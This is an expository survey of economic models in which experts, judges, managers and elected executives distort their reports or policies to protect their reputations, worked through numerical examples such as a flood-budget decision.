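Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, consider two experts who start with different reputations, act at the same time and care about their relative reputations. Each expert either knows the truth or has an imperfect signal, and an expert's reputation is the probability the evaluator gives to their knowing the truth. Suppose the stronger expert has a reputation of 0.8 and the weaker one 0.4, an imperfect signal is right 60% of the time, and the evaluator expects honest reports but never learns the truth. If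 the two agree, their reputations become 0.85 and 0.51. If they disagree, the evaluator mostly blames the weaker one, and the reputations fall to 0.68 and 0.11. Both experts are worse regarded when they disagree, but the stronger one's lead is 0.57 instead of 0.33.

The stronger expert therefore has an incentive to contradict her own signal, which is her best guide to what the weaker expert will recommend. This incentive can grow as signals become more accurate, because she can then predict the weaker expert's recommendation better. The weaker expert can do no better than report honestly. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that the stronger expert contradicts her signal only if the experts' reputations are far apart and the evaluator is unlikely to learn the truth. Experts with equal reputations report honestly.

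These models differ on who contradicts expectations. Yoon suggests that people with good reputations imitate others because they have more to lose from a mistake than to gain from a success, while people with poor reputations take the risk. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome hurts them less. Part of the difference comes from whether mistakes are discovered. Yoon's forecasters are always judged against the result, whereas the stronger expert in Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's model relies on the evaluator not finding out who was right.

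Knowing their own ability also does not by itself determine whether experts herd or contradict expectations. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez point out that experts who know their ability herd in some models, including one by Gentzkow and Shapiro from 2006.

### Appeals, precedent and the choice of judges

A judge's mistake may never be discovered unless the losing side appeals, and Levy's model of careerist judges takes this into account. The loser appeals if the chance of a reversal is worth more than the cost, and the higher court always finds the correct ruling. Litigants know that rulings against earlier decisions are more likely to be wrong, so they appeal against them more often. When earlier decisions are right with probability 0.7, litigants appeal against about 41% of rulings that contradict those decisions and 14% of rulings that follow them. A weak judge who contradicts earlier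 decisions is therefore more likely to be exposed, and some weak judges follow them to avoid this.

Levy finds that judges behave better when a panel from outside the legal profession decides their promotions, as British reformers proposed in 2003, than when senior judges do. Senior judges can work out whether a colleague ruled correctly even when nobody appeals, while the outside panel learns this only from appeals. Under the outside panel, a weak judge can therefore hide a lack of ability by following precedent. If senior judges always learn the truth, this is impossible, and more judges take the risk of contradicting precedent.

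The choice of panel makes little difference in the numerical case. When earlier decisions are right 70% of the time, the dividing line is about 0.539 with senior judges and 0.544 with outsiders. Most of the distortion remains with either panel. Levy sets aside the question of which panel is better at picking able judges.

Levy shows that making precedent binding leads judges to contradict it more often. Suppose the higher court sometimes reverses a correct ruling because it departs from precedent. Litigants then appeal more against contrary rulings, but a reversal no longer proves that the judge was wrong, so it harms her reputation less. The rule therefore weakens the evidence of error that had deterred weak judges from contradicting precedent.

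### From judges to elected politicians

Unlike a promotion panel, voters choose between the incumbent and a particular challenger, so a better reputation helps the incumbent only if it changes that choice. Suppose, as in the previous section's level race, that the challenger has high ability with probability 0.5 and the incumbent values second-term gains at 0.9 of first-term gains. Suppose also that the prior is 0.6, the low-ability incumbent's engineers are right only 55% of the time, and voters cannot learn the result before the election.

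If low-ability incumbents always kept the budget, as honesty requires, voters would replace every incumbent who kept it and re-elect every one who raised it. In equilibrium, about 82% of low-ability incumbents whose engineers advise raising the budget do so, even though they think keeping it is more likely to be right. Voters re-elect incumbents who raised the budget 19 percentage points more often than those who kept it. The same election leads to pandering when the engineers are more accurate than the prior and to anti-pandering when they are less accurate. Levy's mechanism therefore carries over to elections, and it should appear mainly on questions where the public is confident and weak politicians have little information of their own.

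Timing also matters because voters usually see a policy long before they see its consequences, whereas the evaluator in Levy's 2004 model learns whether the decision was right. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) treats this difference as basic to the study of experts' careers. In the illustration with an accuracy of 0.55, contradicting expectations can benefit a politician in both situations, but the advantage is much larger when voters see only the policy.

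Voters' doubts about congruence are a more serious obstacle. Unlike a judge, who may seem learned for departing from precedent, a politician who departs from public opinion may seem to serve someone else. Suppose that, in the illustration with an accuracy of 0.55, some politicians would choose the unpopular policy whatever the facts, perhaps because contractors support them. The others choose honestly, and voters want a politician who is both able and free of this bias.

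If 10% of politicians are biased, choosing the unpopular policy still makes a politician look better, since 64% of those who choose it are able and unbiased, against 37.5% of those who choose the popular policy. If 25% are biased, the two choices look equally good, and above that share the unpopular one looks worse. Levy's results still hold when decision makers have a weak wish to prove that they hold the right views, but Levy cites work by Stephen Morris showing that a strong wish may prevent decisions from conveying any information. Voters often doubt the views of elected politicians much more than those of judges, so the mechanism should work best for politicians whose loyalty voters take for granted.

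If journalists investigate unpopular policies more closely than popular ones, they might affect politicians as appeals affect judges. In Levy's model, the prospect of an appeal discourages weak judges from contradicting previous decisions, because contradiction already improves their reputation and an appeal could undo that gain. An incumbent who engages in fake leadership, however, chooses the unpopular policy because it will be scrutinized. Closer scrutiny of unpopular policies can therefore deter politicians who would gain simply by choosing them, but encourage those who are about to lose.

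## Exaggerating private information in order to look well informed

Levy's officials have only two options, but when a policy can take any size, a politician can move in the right direction and go too far. Prendergast and Stole study this exaggeration in a manager who decides, over several periods, how much to invest in a project of uncertain profitability. He receives private signals about the project over time, and an able manager learns faster because his signals are more accurate. Employers see his investments but not his signals. In Valsecchi's (2008) account of the model in *Learning from Experts*, the manager cares about both the project's revenue and his reputation at the end of each period.

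The manager's early exaggeration and his later reluctance to change course both come from the way estimates move as people learn.

### Able people's estimates are more spread out

Let the state be the best investment for the project, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Half of managers are able and receive signals with noise variance 0.25. The other half are weak, and their signals have noise variance 1. Each manager knows which type he is. By the weighted average from the opening section, an able manager's best estimate is 0.8 times his signal, and a weak manager's is 0.5 times his.

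Honest estimates vary more as information improves. The weak manager's raw signals have a higher variance than the able manager's, 2 against 1.25, because they contain more noise. But he discounts them more heavily, so his estimates have a variance of 0.5 (0.25 × 2), against 0.8 (0.64 × 1.25) for the able manager. Someone with no information would always estimate 0, and the estimates of someone who knew the truth would have the same variance as the truth, which is 1.

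Suppose employers expect every manager to invest exactly his estimate, *y*. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at *y* gives the odds that he is able:

odds = √(0.5/0.8) × exp(0.375*y*²) ≈ 0.79 × exp(0.375*y*²)

| Investment, if everyone is honest | Reputation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.96 |

A cut in investment earns a manager the same reputation as an increase of the same size. A manager who leaves investment at 0 looks slightly worse than average, because weak managers more often have no reason to change it.

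### Why honesty is not an equilibrium

Suppose a manager's estimate is 1, and he values raising his reputation from 0 to 1 as much as avoiding a squared error of 1. If he invests 1.1 instead of 1, he adds 0.01 to his expected loss but raises his reputation by about 0.02, from 0.535 to 0.554, so he gains by exaggerating. The loss from a small exaggeration is its square, while the gain in reputation is proportional to the exaggeration. Even a slight concern for reputation therefore leads a manager to depart from his honest estimate, unless that estimate is 0.

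Employers who understand this expect exaggeration and allow for it. Able and weak managers with the same estimate face the same trade-off, so they invest the same amount, and employers can work back from the investment to the estimate. Let *A*(*y*) be the equilibrium investment of a manager whose estimate is *y*, *R*(*y*) the reputation that this estimate deserves, and *r* the weight he puts on reputation. In equilibrium he must gain nothing by passing for someone with a slightly higher estimate:

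2 × (*A*(*y*) − *y*) × *A*′(*y*) = *r* × *R*′(*y*)

The left side is the extra loss from the larger investment, and the right side is the value of the extra reputation. If *r* = 1 and a manager whose estimate is 0 does not distort, a manager whose estimate is 1 invests about 1.09, and one whose estimate is 2 invests about 2.13. If *r* = 10, the manager whose estimate is 1 invests about 1.59.

Exaggerating doesn't improve his reputation. Employers still infer an estimate of 1, so his reputation is 0.53, the same as if everyone were honest. But if he alone stopped exaggerating and invested 1 when *r* = 1, employers would take his estimate to be about 0.92, and his reputation would fall to 0.52.

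The reward in this example rises linearly with reputation. Models of bold behaviour often assume that a top reputation brings disproportionately large rewards, which makes gambling attractive, but Prendergast and Stole stress that their results do not depend on how rewards vary with reputation.

The argument depends on managers knowing how good their information is. Otherwise, they would all give the same weight to the same signal, and weak managers' choices would be more scattered because their signals are. If managers chose honestly, a signal of 0 would give them a reputation of 0.56 and a signal of 3 only 0.25, so they would want to look moderate. In the previous section, this self-knowledge likewise determined whether managers herded or contradicted others.

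### Why later choices move too little

Suppose the manager now receives a second signal, as accurate as his first, and revises his estimate. The first signal left the able manager with a remaining variance of only 0.2 and the weak manager with 0.5. After the second signal, these fall to about 0.11 and 0.33. The variance of the revision equals this drop, which is 0.09 for the able manager and 0.17 for the weak one. A large revision now suggests a weak manager, because an able one's first estimate would have been more accurate.

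If employers still expect honesty, a manager who first invested 1 and stays there raises his reputation from 0.53 to 0.61. Moving to 1.5 lowers it to 0.45, and moving to 2 lowers it to 0.10. Moving down to 0.5 or 0 lowers it just as much. With *r* = 1, a manager whose new estimate is 1.5 would do best to move only to about 1.3.

How soon this reversal comes depends on the quality of the signals. If the noise variances were 2 for able managers and 4 for weak ones, able managers would revise more at the second and third decisions and less from the fourth on. The reversal may never come if able people's later information improves enough. For example, if both managers' first signals have a noise variance of 1 but the able manager's second signal has a noise variance of 0.25, the variance of his revision is 0.33, compared with 0.17 for the weak manager, and changing one's mind becomes a sign of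 ability. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) cites a 2007 model by Li with this result. It also cites two studies of forecasters, by Hong, Kubik and Solomon and by Lamont, which found that older and more established people made bolder predictions, the opposite of Prendergast and Stole's pattern.

Prendergast and Stole compare reluctance to reverse a decision to what psychologists call the reduction of cognitive dissonance, where people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. But the manager in their model knows that the project needs a different investment, and he holds back because of what the change would reveal. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989) had already explained a manager's refusal to abandon a failing course by his concern for his reputation. In that model, the manager can persist in a mistake only when the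 information against it is private.

### When the evaluator later learns the truth

Employers in Prendergast and Stole's model never see the state. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who only gives advice, and whose evaluator compares the advice with the state once it is known. The expert cares only about his reputation, and his choice of message has no direct effect on his payoff.

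If the expert does not know his own ability, he wants to shade his report towards the prior. In a version with normal distributions, an expert whose signal is 2 and who therefore expects the state to be 1 wants to claim a signal of 1, because 1 will probably be closer to the truth than 2. An extreme report is likely to look like noise when the truth comes out.

An expert who knows his ability may want to do the reverse. Much depends on what the evaluator takes a report to be. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the expert still leans towards the prior if the evaluator expects him to state his raw signal, but exaggerates if the evaluator expects his best estimate. The manager example shows why. When an expert reports an estimate *m* and the state turns out to be *x*, the odds that he is able become

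odds = 1.25 × exp(0.375*m*² − 1.5(*m* − *x*)²)

The term 0.375*m*² is the same premium for boldness as before, and the other term is a penalty for error. A report of 2 earns a reputation of 0.85 if the state is 2, 0.56 if it is 1, and 0.01 if it is 0. Without the check, an expert whom the evaluator believed to be honest would claim the largest estimate he could. With it, an expert whose estimate is 1 would do best to claim about 1.3 if he is able and 1.5 if he is weak. The check therefore limits exaggeration but does not remove the temptation, because slightly overstating an honest estimate reduces expected accuracy only a little.

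In equilibrium the evaluator allows for the temptation to exaggerate, but because reports are only words, the expert can respond by exaggerating further, and precise reports lose their meaning. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honest reporting is an equilibrium only in special cases, such as when the prior gives no information about the state. When the distributions are bell curves, there is always an equilibrium in which the expert conveys only whether his signal is above or below the prior mean. In the example, the evaluator would read "above" as an estimate of 0.64, whether the expert's own estimate was 0.1 or 2. In a related model, *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2005) finds that the expert never effectively conveys more than two messages.

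Able experts lose the most precision this way. Their estimates are more often far from the prior, and they have to send the same message as weaker experts whose estimates are closer to it. As a result, when experts try to look able by being extreme, the ablest sound too moderate more often than others do.

The manager's choices remain informative because exaggerating costs him revenue. Ottaviani and Sørensen point to this difference, which also exists between what politicians say and what they do. A minister loses nothing by exaggerating a forecast of river levels, so voters may learn little more from it than "worse than you think". An exaggerated flood budget leads to worse results, so if the minister cares about results, voters can infer from the budget how alarming the estimate was. But they also bear the consequences of the exaggerated budget.

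Honest reporting usually fails in *Reputational cheap talk*, even though the expert's career depends on a reputation for accurate information. Keane and Runkle, whom Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) quote in a companion paper on professional forecasters, argued instead that analysts' forecasts measure their true expectations because their livelihoods depend on being accurate.

### Speaking early

A person can also look well informed by making a prediction early. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, an analyst can make one prediction about a yes-or-no event before it is settled, or say nothing. He is either an expert, who may at some point learn the answer, or a quack, who never does, and he knows which he is. Observers update his reputation in every period and again when the answer comes out.

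Suppose there are two periods, all types are equally likely, and both answers are equally likely. In each period, an expert who doesn't yet know the answer has an even chance of learning it. Suppose also that the analyst's payoff is the square of the odds that he is an expert, so a top reputation is worth far more than a good one. The equilibrium reputations are then as follows.

| What the analyst does | Reputation just afterwards | If the prediction is right | If it is wrong |
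|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts in period 1 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Predicts in period 2 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Never predicts | 0.51, then 0.56 | – | – |

Experts speak as soon as they know, because observers give more credit to early predictions. Because quacks guess, any prediction slightly lowers the analyst's reputation until the answer is known. Smirnov and Starkov find that predictions can be spread over several dates only if a top reputation is valuable enough for quacks to take this risk. The shape of the reward therefore matters here, although it did not for Prendergast and Stole's manager. One reason is that an analyst can stay silent and settle for a safe reputation, whereas a manager who leaves his investment unchanged has still made a choice that employers interpret.

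In *Investment Timing and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2024), an agent who wants to look like a good learner decides when to make an irreversible investment. His concern for reputation can make him invest sooner or later than he otherwise would.

### From managers to politicians

A newly elected leader is in a similar position to the manager at the start of the project. She has private information and no record on the question, and her audience will take a bold first decision as a sign that she is well informed. Later in office, the audience will take a change of course as a sign that she was wrong.

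In this model, voters who distrust reversals reason correctly, since able leaders need fewer of them. But their distrust harms them, because it leads leaders to respond only partly to new evidence. A successor with no earlier decision to defend can respond fully, so large policy changes would be more common just after a change of leader. The same would happen if successors had different preferences, so this pattern alone would be weak evidence for the model.

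Whether late stubbornness counts as pandering or anti-pandering depends on which voter expectation it is compared with. Suppose a leader raised the flood budget by 1 and now believes that an increase of 0.5 would be right, but cuts the increase only to 0.7. She is anti-pandering relative to what voters expected before she took office, which was no increase, but pandering relative to the increase of 1 that they came to expect after her first decision.

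The manager faces no vote, so any gain in reputation benefits him. An incumbent needs only to beat the challenger, and this changes who exaggerates. If the challenger's reputation is 0.5 and voters expect honesty, the table of honest choices shows that an incumbent needs a policy change of at least 0.79 to win. Incumbents with larger estimates can follow them and still win. Those with estimates slightly below 0.79 have a strong reason to exaggerate up to it, while those far below would have to distort policy too much to make it worthwhile.

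Suppose an incumbent would accept a squared error of up to 0.25 in order to win, and so would exaggerate by up to 0.5 to reach the bar. Voters who knew this would raise the bar to about 1.06. If they reject anyone who falls short, the incumbents who exaggerate to reach that bar are on average exactly as able as the challenger. Exaggeration is then concentrated among incumbents with estimates between 0.56 and 1.06 in either direction, whereas everyone exaggerates in the manager's model. Bils's 2023 model of executives in a crisis develops the electoral case.

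A vote may even help well-informed people be honest. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) consider a judge who must pick one of two speakers, one who knows the state and a quack who knows nothing. They apply this to chatbots that human evaluators compare and media outlets that compete for an audience, but a voter choosing between two candidates is in a similar position. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The judge receives a signal that is within, say, 0.5 of the state, so she can rule out any claim further than that from her signal.

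A quack survives this test half the time if he claims 0 but only a quarter of the time if he claims 1, so quacks would prefer to make moderate claims. If both speakers' claims are plausible, the judge has no reason to prefer either. Hörner and Onuchic show that if she then leans towards the more extreme claim, she cancels the advantage of moderation, and the informed speaker does best by telling the truth. This works only because she is choosing between speakers. If, like Prendergast and Stole's employers, she rewarded each speaker according to the reputation he deserved, she would have to reward two equally credible speakers equally and could not favour the bolder one. In a version with a single speaker, Hörner and Onuchic find that the quack may anti-pander.

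## Executives who overreact or posture in a crisis

An executive in a crisis usually has to act before anyone can check her reasons, and voters may judge her mostly by how much she did. *Overreacting and Posturing* (Bils 2023) models an incumbent in this position. Like Prendergast and Stole's manager, she wants to look well informed, but only because it helps her beat a challenger. In the model, well-informed incumbents overreact by choosing a bolder policy than their information calls for. Some poorly informed ones posture by acting boldly to pass for well informed.

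### The set-up

Suppose the crisis is a rising river, and the state is the right change to the flood budget, drawn from a prior with mean 0 and variance *V*. An informed incumbent knows the state exactly, and an uninformed one knows only the prior. The incumbent knows whether she is informed, and she can choose a change of any size, up or down. Voters see her choice but not the state, then either reelect her or elect a challenger who is informed with probability *q*. The winner faces a new state in a second and last term. Bils shows in an extension that the incumbent has less reason to exaggerate if voters may learn the state before they vote.

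Everyone, including a politician who has lost office, bears a loss equal to the square of the distance between policy and the state of the world. A politician also receives a benefit *B* for each term in office. No election follows the second term, so an informed officeholder then matches policy to the state exactly, while an uninformed one leaves the budget unchanged, which causes an expected loss of *V*. Voters therefore prefer the candidate who is more likely to be informed.

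If incumbents chose honestly in the first term, voters could perfectly distinguish the informed from the uninformed, because the uninformed would choose 0 and the informed would choose the state, which is almost never exactly 0. Voters would then take any change as proof of knowledge, so an uninformed incumbent could raise the budget by 0.01 and keep her job with almost no downside. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, and voters have to demand a change large enough to make bluffing unattractive.

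### How large a change voters demand

Compare an uninformed incumbent's two options. If she leaves the budget alone, she gets *B* − *V* this term, loses the election, and expects −(1 − *q*)*V* from the challenger's policy next term. If she makes a change of size *T* and wins, she gets *B* − *V* − *T*² this term and *B* − *V* next term. The two totals are equal when

*T*² = *B* − *qV*

The right side is the value of a second term to her. She gains the office benefit but gives up the chance that an informed challenger would make better policy, which would benefit her too. Above this threshold, she loses more by bluffing than she gains from a second term. If *B* is less than *qV*, she would rather hand over to the challenger, so she has no reason to bluff.

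If the state has a standard normal distribution (*V* = 1) and each candidate has a 0.5 probability of being informed, the threshold is 1 when the office benefit *B* is 1.5 and 2 when *B* is 4.5. An uninformed policy causes an average loss of 1, so an incumbent with *B* = 1.5 values a term in office 1.5 times as much as avoiding one term of uninformed policy.

### Who overreacts and who postures

In equilibrium, voters re-elect the incumbent only if she raises or cuts the budget by at least *T*. An informed incumbent makes the right change and wins if it is larger than *T*. If it is smaller, she changes the budget by *T* instead. With *B* = 1.5, an incumbent who knows the budget should rise by 0.2 raises it by 1.

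An informed incumbent is willing to jump to the threshold of 1 even when the problem is close to 0. Doing so gives her a squared error of 1, while losing the election would lower her payoff by 2, which is the office benefit of 1.5 plus the 0.5 she expects to lose under a challenger who may be uninformed. An uninformed incumbent would lose only 1 by leaving office, because she would make poor policy in a second term anyway. The threshold is therefore informative, since informed incumbents strictly prefer to reach it and uninformed ones are indifferent.

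Uninformed incumbents are indifferent between posturing and choosing the popular policy of 0, so some may do each. Those who posture raise or cut the budget by exactly *T*, and those who choose 0 lose the election. A posturing incumbent doesn't know which direction is right, so she moves the budget the wrong way half the time.

Voters tolerate posturing only up to a limit. They will keep an incumbent who raised the budget by *T* as long as she is at least as likely as the challenger to be informed. By Bayes' rule, that holds if the probability that an uninformed incumbent postures upwards is no more than

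[*p*(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *p*)*q*)] × P(state is between 0 and *T*),

where *p* is the incumbent's reputation before she acts. The same limit applies to cuts, with the probability that the state lies between −*T* and 0. In a level race the fraction in front equals 1. With a threshold of 1, up to 34% of uninformed incumbents can therefore posture in each direction, or 68% in all. If the incumbent starts behind, at *p* = 0.3, the total falls to 29%. The overreacting incumbents provide the cover, because voters who see an increase of exactly 1 cannot tell whether it came from someone who knew that 0.2 was right or from someone who knew nothing.

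Any amount of posturing from zero up to this limit is an equilibrium, so the model's prediction about the amount is weaker than its prediction about the threshold.

Outside observers, like voters, have difficulty telling whether an executive's action went further than his information justified. *Showing Off*, a study of executives who act unilaterally, notes that many people see President Reagan's 1983 invasion of Grenada as foreign policy made with an eye to public opinion. Even if they are right, the invasion may not have gone further than his information justified.

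In Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's theory of pandering, an incumbent who is far ahead or far behind has no reason to distort policy. Here, by contrast, the threshold does not depend on the incumbent's own reputation, because she can win even if she is far behind by proving that she is informed, and she loses even if she is far ahead by revealing that she is not. A stronger challenger lowers the threshold, since an uninformed incumbent is then happier to be replaced. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.77.

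An incumbent who starts well ahead is an exception. If *p* is 0.7, the limit on posturing exceeds 100%, and the model also has equilibria in which every uninformed incumbent postures and voters accept smaller changes, which can be as small as 0.57 in the example.

### What it costs voters

The table gives voters' total expected loss over both terms in the level race. For comparison, the loss would be 0.75 if every incumbent chose honestly and voters then replaced the uninformed ones. It would be 1 if an official drawn from the same pool served both terms without facing an election.

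| Office benefit | Threshold | Informed incumbents who overreact | Voters' loss with no posturing | Voters' loss with the most posturing they tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 68% | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 95% | 1.65 | 3.80 |

Voters are still better off with an election when the benefit of holding office is modest and no incumbent postures. Overreaction makes first-term policy worse, but it shows voters exactly who is informed, and the better second term more than makes up for the loss. When incumbents posture as much as voters will tolerate, voters would be better off without an election. Posturing leads to bad policy and keeps the incumbent responsible for it in office.

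With the larger benefit, the informed incumbent's expected loss in her first term is 1.80, compared with 1 for an uninformed incumbent who leaves the budget alone whatever the state. The informed incumbent does more damage once the office benefit exceeds about 3.1. Presenting an early version of the model, Bils (2019) noted that institutions often give executives authority because they are presumed to have expertise, and that overreacting and posturing undermine this reason for delegating to them. In line with the example, Bils shows that when office is valuable enough, voters become worse off if the incumbent is more likely to be informed, but they always gain from a challenger who is more likely to be informed.

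The value of office also drives a related result in *Electoral Gambles* (Cugnon de Sévricourt, 2025), where incumbents choose how risky their policies are. When holding office is valuable enough, weak incumbents choose riskier policies to improve their chance of re-election, which harms voters. The harm in this model comes from weak politicians hoping for a lucky result, whereas in Bils's model able politicians distort policy too.

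### What voters conclude from a policy nobody chooses

With a threshold of 1, no incumbent ever raises the budget by 0.5. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't determine what voters would believe if one did, yet the equilibrium depends on those beliefs. If voters took an increase of 0.5 as a sign of knowledge, an informed incumbent could make modest changes and stay in office, and uninformed incumbents would copy her.

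Theorists deal with this by restricting which beliefs count as reasonable. Bils uses the D1 rule, which goes back to work by Banks and Sobel in 1987 and is defined in Wolitzky (2024), *Signaling Games*. Under D1, voters who see an unexpected choice consider how likely re-election would have to be for each type of politician to gain from it. If one type would strictly gain at every chance of re-election that would make a second type willing to make that choice, voters rule out the second type.

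For an increase of 0.5 in the example, the chances work out as follows.

| Incumbent | Re-election chance that would make her willing to choose 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Uninformed | 25% |
| Informed, knows the right change is 0 | 62.5% |
| Informed, knows the right change is 0.5 | 87.5% |

The uninformed incumbent is the easiest to tempt, because doing nothing and losing is no worse for her than reaching the threshold. The informed incumbent already has a safe route to a second term that she values highly, so she will give it up only for a near-certain win. Under D1, voters therefore conclude that a politician who raised the budget by 0.5 is uninformed, and they vote her out. The incumbent who knows that 0.5 is exactly right is the least likely of the three to choose it.

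D1 also stops the threshold from rising above 1. Suppose voters treated any change smaller than 1.4 as a sign of ignorance. Every informed incumbent with a milder problem would then choose 1.4, no uninformed one would follow, and voters would never see evidence against their belief. About 84% of informed incumbents would overreact. D1 rules this out because an uninformed incumbent would lose by choosing 1.2 even if it guaranteed re-election, while an informed one who knew that 1.2 was right would want to choose it. Voters must therefore take 1.2 as a sign of knowledge, and the same reasoning brings the threshold down to 1. Cho and Kreps's "intuitive criterion", a weaker rule that Wolitzky describes, is enough for this step.

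D1 has critics. Cho and Kreps motivated their rule with imaginary speeches in which a player who does something unexpected explains what others should infer from it. Wolitzky reports the objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the model should include them. Fudenberg and He (2017) object that most rules of this kind restrict beliefs without an account of how people form them. In their alternative, people learn what an unusual action means because inexperienced players occasionally try it.

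We can run a similar test here by adding a small share of officials who act sincerely, as Maskin and Tirole did. Suppose a few informed incumbents always choose the right policy, whatever it does to their careers. Voters then see some increases of 0.5 that come from informed incumbents. Uninformed incumbents copy these increases until voters can no longer tell the two groups apart. In the end, voters re-elect with probability one quarter an incumbent who chose 0.5, which leaves the uninformed indifferent about copying.

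An ambitious incumbent who knows that 0.5 is the right policy still prefers to jump to 1. Staying at 0.5 gives her a 25% chance of a gain worth 2, or 0.5 in expectation, while jumping gives her the full 2 minus 0.25. So an equilibrium with the same threshold exists even when Bayes' rule determines voters' beliefs after every policy and D1 is not needed. The only difference is that voters judge moderate responses less harshly, so the overreaction result is more robust than its reliance on D1 suggests.

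### If weak incumbents have some information

Real executives have briefings and staff, so an incumbent who knows no more than the public is an extreme case. Bils calls this assumption stark, and the online appendix to *Overreacting and Posturing* relaxes it by giving the weak incumbent a noisy signal of the state of the world. In that version, the able incumbent still knows the state exactly, and both candidates are equally likely to be able.

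Suppose the noise and the state both have variance 1, so a weak incumbent's best estimate is half her signal. As in the manager's case, able incumbents' honest choices are more spread out, so if everyone were honest, voters would re-elect only incumbents who changed the budget by at least 0.83. Weak incumbents whose estimates fell slightly short of that threshold would exaggerate to reach it. In the equilibrium that Bils describes, the threshold rises until a weak incumbent with an estimate of exactly 0.83 is indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. With an office benefit of 1.5, she would exaggerate by at most 1.12, so the threshold is 1.95.

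A little knowledge among weak incumbents therefore almost doubles the threshold, which approaches about 2.22 as their signals become perfect. An incumbent with some evidence of a serious problem can look able without straying as far from her own estimate, so voters have to set a higher threshold.

Behaviour also differs from the baseline, where every informed incumbent with a mild problem jumps. Here, jumping is not worthwhile for an able incumbent who knows that the right change is smaller than about 0.63, so she chooses the right policy and loses. Able incumbents do this 47% of the time and overreact another 48% of the time. About 23% of weak incumbents posture, and they now tend to move in the right direction. Able incumbents win 53% of the time and weak ones 24%, so voters still favour ability, but they also remove many able people who responded sensibly to a small problem.

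The exact threshold is less certain in this version, because the appendix establishes one equilibrium without ruling out others. In the example, voters could also use a threshold of 1.5, or any value down to about 1.24, and nobody would gain by deviating. All of these thresholds are above the baseline's 1, but whether better signals steadily raise the threshold depends on which equilibrium arises.

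Bils's result, like Prendergast and Stole's, depends on weak people knowing they are weak, so it best fits executives who know their information is poor. An overconfident executive with bad advisers would also act too boldly, but voters who understood this would hold it against her.

Shaver (2024), in *Signaling Competence Through Policy Revision*, reaches a related conclusion for parties that all have noisy signals of varying quality. Revising a policy that the opposing party passed makes a governing party look competent, while keeping it makes the party look incompetent, so the prospect of re-election pushes parties towards revision. Here too, the temptation to act arises even when less competent parties have some information.

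It does seem to require that policy can vary in size, or that politicians care about results. Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, keep the assumption that an incompetent incumbent knows only what voters know, but give incumbents just two options. They can pay to prevent a possible disaster or do nothing. A competent incumbent knows the actual probability of the disaster, an incompetent one knows only the average, and both care only about re-election. Voters keep an incumbent only if her choice makes her look at least as competent as the challenger.

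Fishman and Klunover find only two equilibria, one in which every incumbent acts and one in which none does, and the competent incumbent's information goes unused in both. Suppose incompetent incumbents always acted, while competent ones acted only when the danger was high. Acting would then be a sign of incompetence, voters would replace anyone who acted, and nobody would act. If incompetent incumbents never acted, acting would be a sign of competence, and everybody would act. Voters would get better policy if they ignored competence and considered only whether the decision looked right.

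In Bils's model, an informed incumbent avoids this problem by choosing a policy so bold that an uninformed incumbent, who also dislikes bad policy, would not copy it. This gets harder as office becomes more valuable. When the office benefit is 4.5, 95% of informed incumbents choose either an increase of 2 or a cut of 2, and voters learn little from that choice if many uninformed incumbents choose the same two policies.

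### Ideological disagreement

So far the candidates have wanted the same policy as voters. Bils then gives each candidate a known bias, so that an incumbent with a bias of 0.5 wants a flood budget 0.5 higher than voters do in every state. The uninformed incumbent's indifference condition gains one term:

*T*² = *B* − *qV* + (distance between the two candidates' biases)²

Losing office now also means living under a successor with different aims. To stay in office, an uninformed incumbent will therefore accept a policy further from the one she prefers, and the threshold *T* has to rise to deter her. *T* is now measured from the incumbent's preferred policy rather than the voters'. With *B* = 1.5, an incumbent's bias of 0.5 and a challenger's of −0.5, *T* rises from 1 to 1.41. The incumbent has to raise the budget by at least 1.91 or cut it by at least 0.91, and the share of informed incumbents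 who overreact rises from 68% to 84%.

Polarisation of this symmetric kind can help the incumbent. More overreaction makes posturing harder to detect, so if uninformed incumbents posture as much as voters allow, the incumbent's chance of re-election rises from 84% to 92%. If nobody postures, it stays at 50%. All of the advantage goes to incumbents whom voters would have removed had they known the truth. Someone who sees incumbents win more often in a polarised country might wrongly conclude that voters are more satisfied with them.

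Even without posturing, voters' expected loss in the example rises from 0.88 to 1.59. Of this increase, 0.50 comes directly from officeholders having different goals from voters, and about 0.22 comes from larger overreactions.

If only the challenger becomes more extreme, the incumbent's chance of winning also rises or stays the same. Bils finds that the incumbent can sometimes gain by becoming more extreme herself, because the higher threshold allows more posturing. This happens only when the office benefit, *B*, is low. In the example, starting from two unbiased candidates, *B* must be between 0.5 and about 0.62. Above that, voters' dislike of her bias outweighs the effect.

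A lopsided race removes the distortion. If an incumbent is so biased that voters would reject her even if they knew she was informed, she gains nothing by looking informed, so she follows her own judgement. In the example, this happens against an unbiased challenger once her bias exceeds about 0.71. The voters' expected loss is then about 1.5, compared with at least 1.65 under an unbiased incumbent who values office at 4.5 and might win. Bils shows that when office is valuable enough, voters can prefer an incumbent who disagrees with them just enough to be certain of losing. If the challenger is very biased instead, an unbiased incumbent is certain to win and has no reason to distort policy, so she is the best choice for voters.

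In another extension, the candidates agree about the flood but disagree on a separate question, such as taxes. The formula for the threshold stays the same, so a wider split over taxes produces more extreme flood budgets in both directions.

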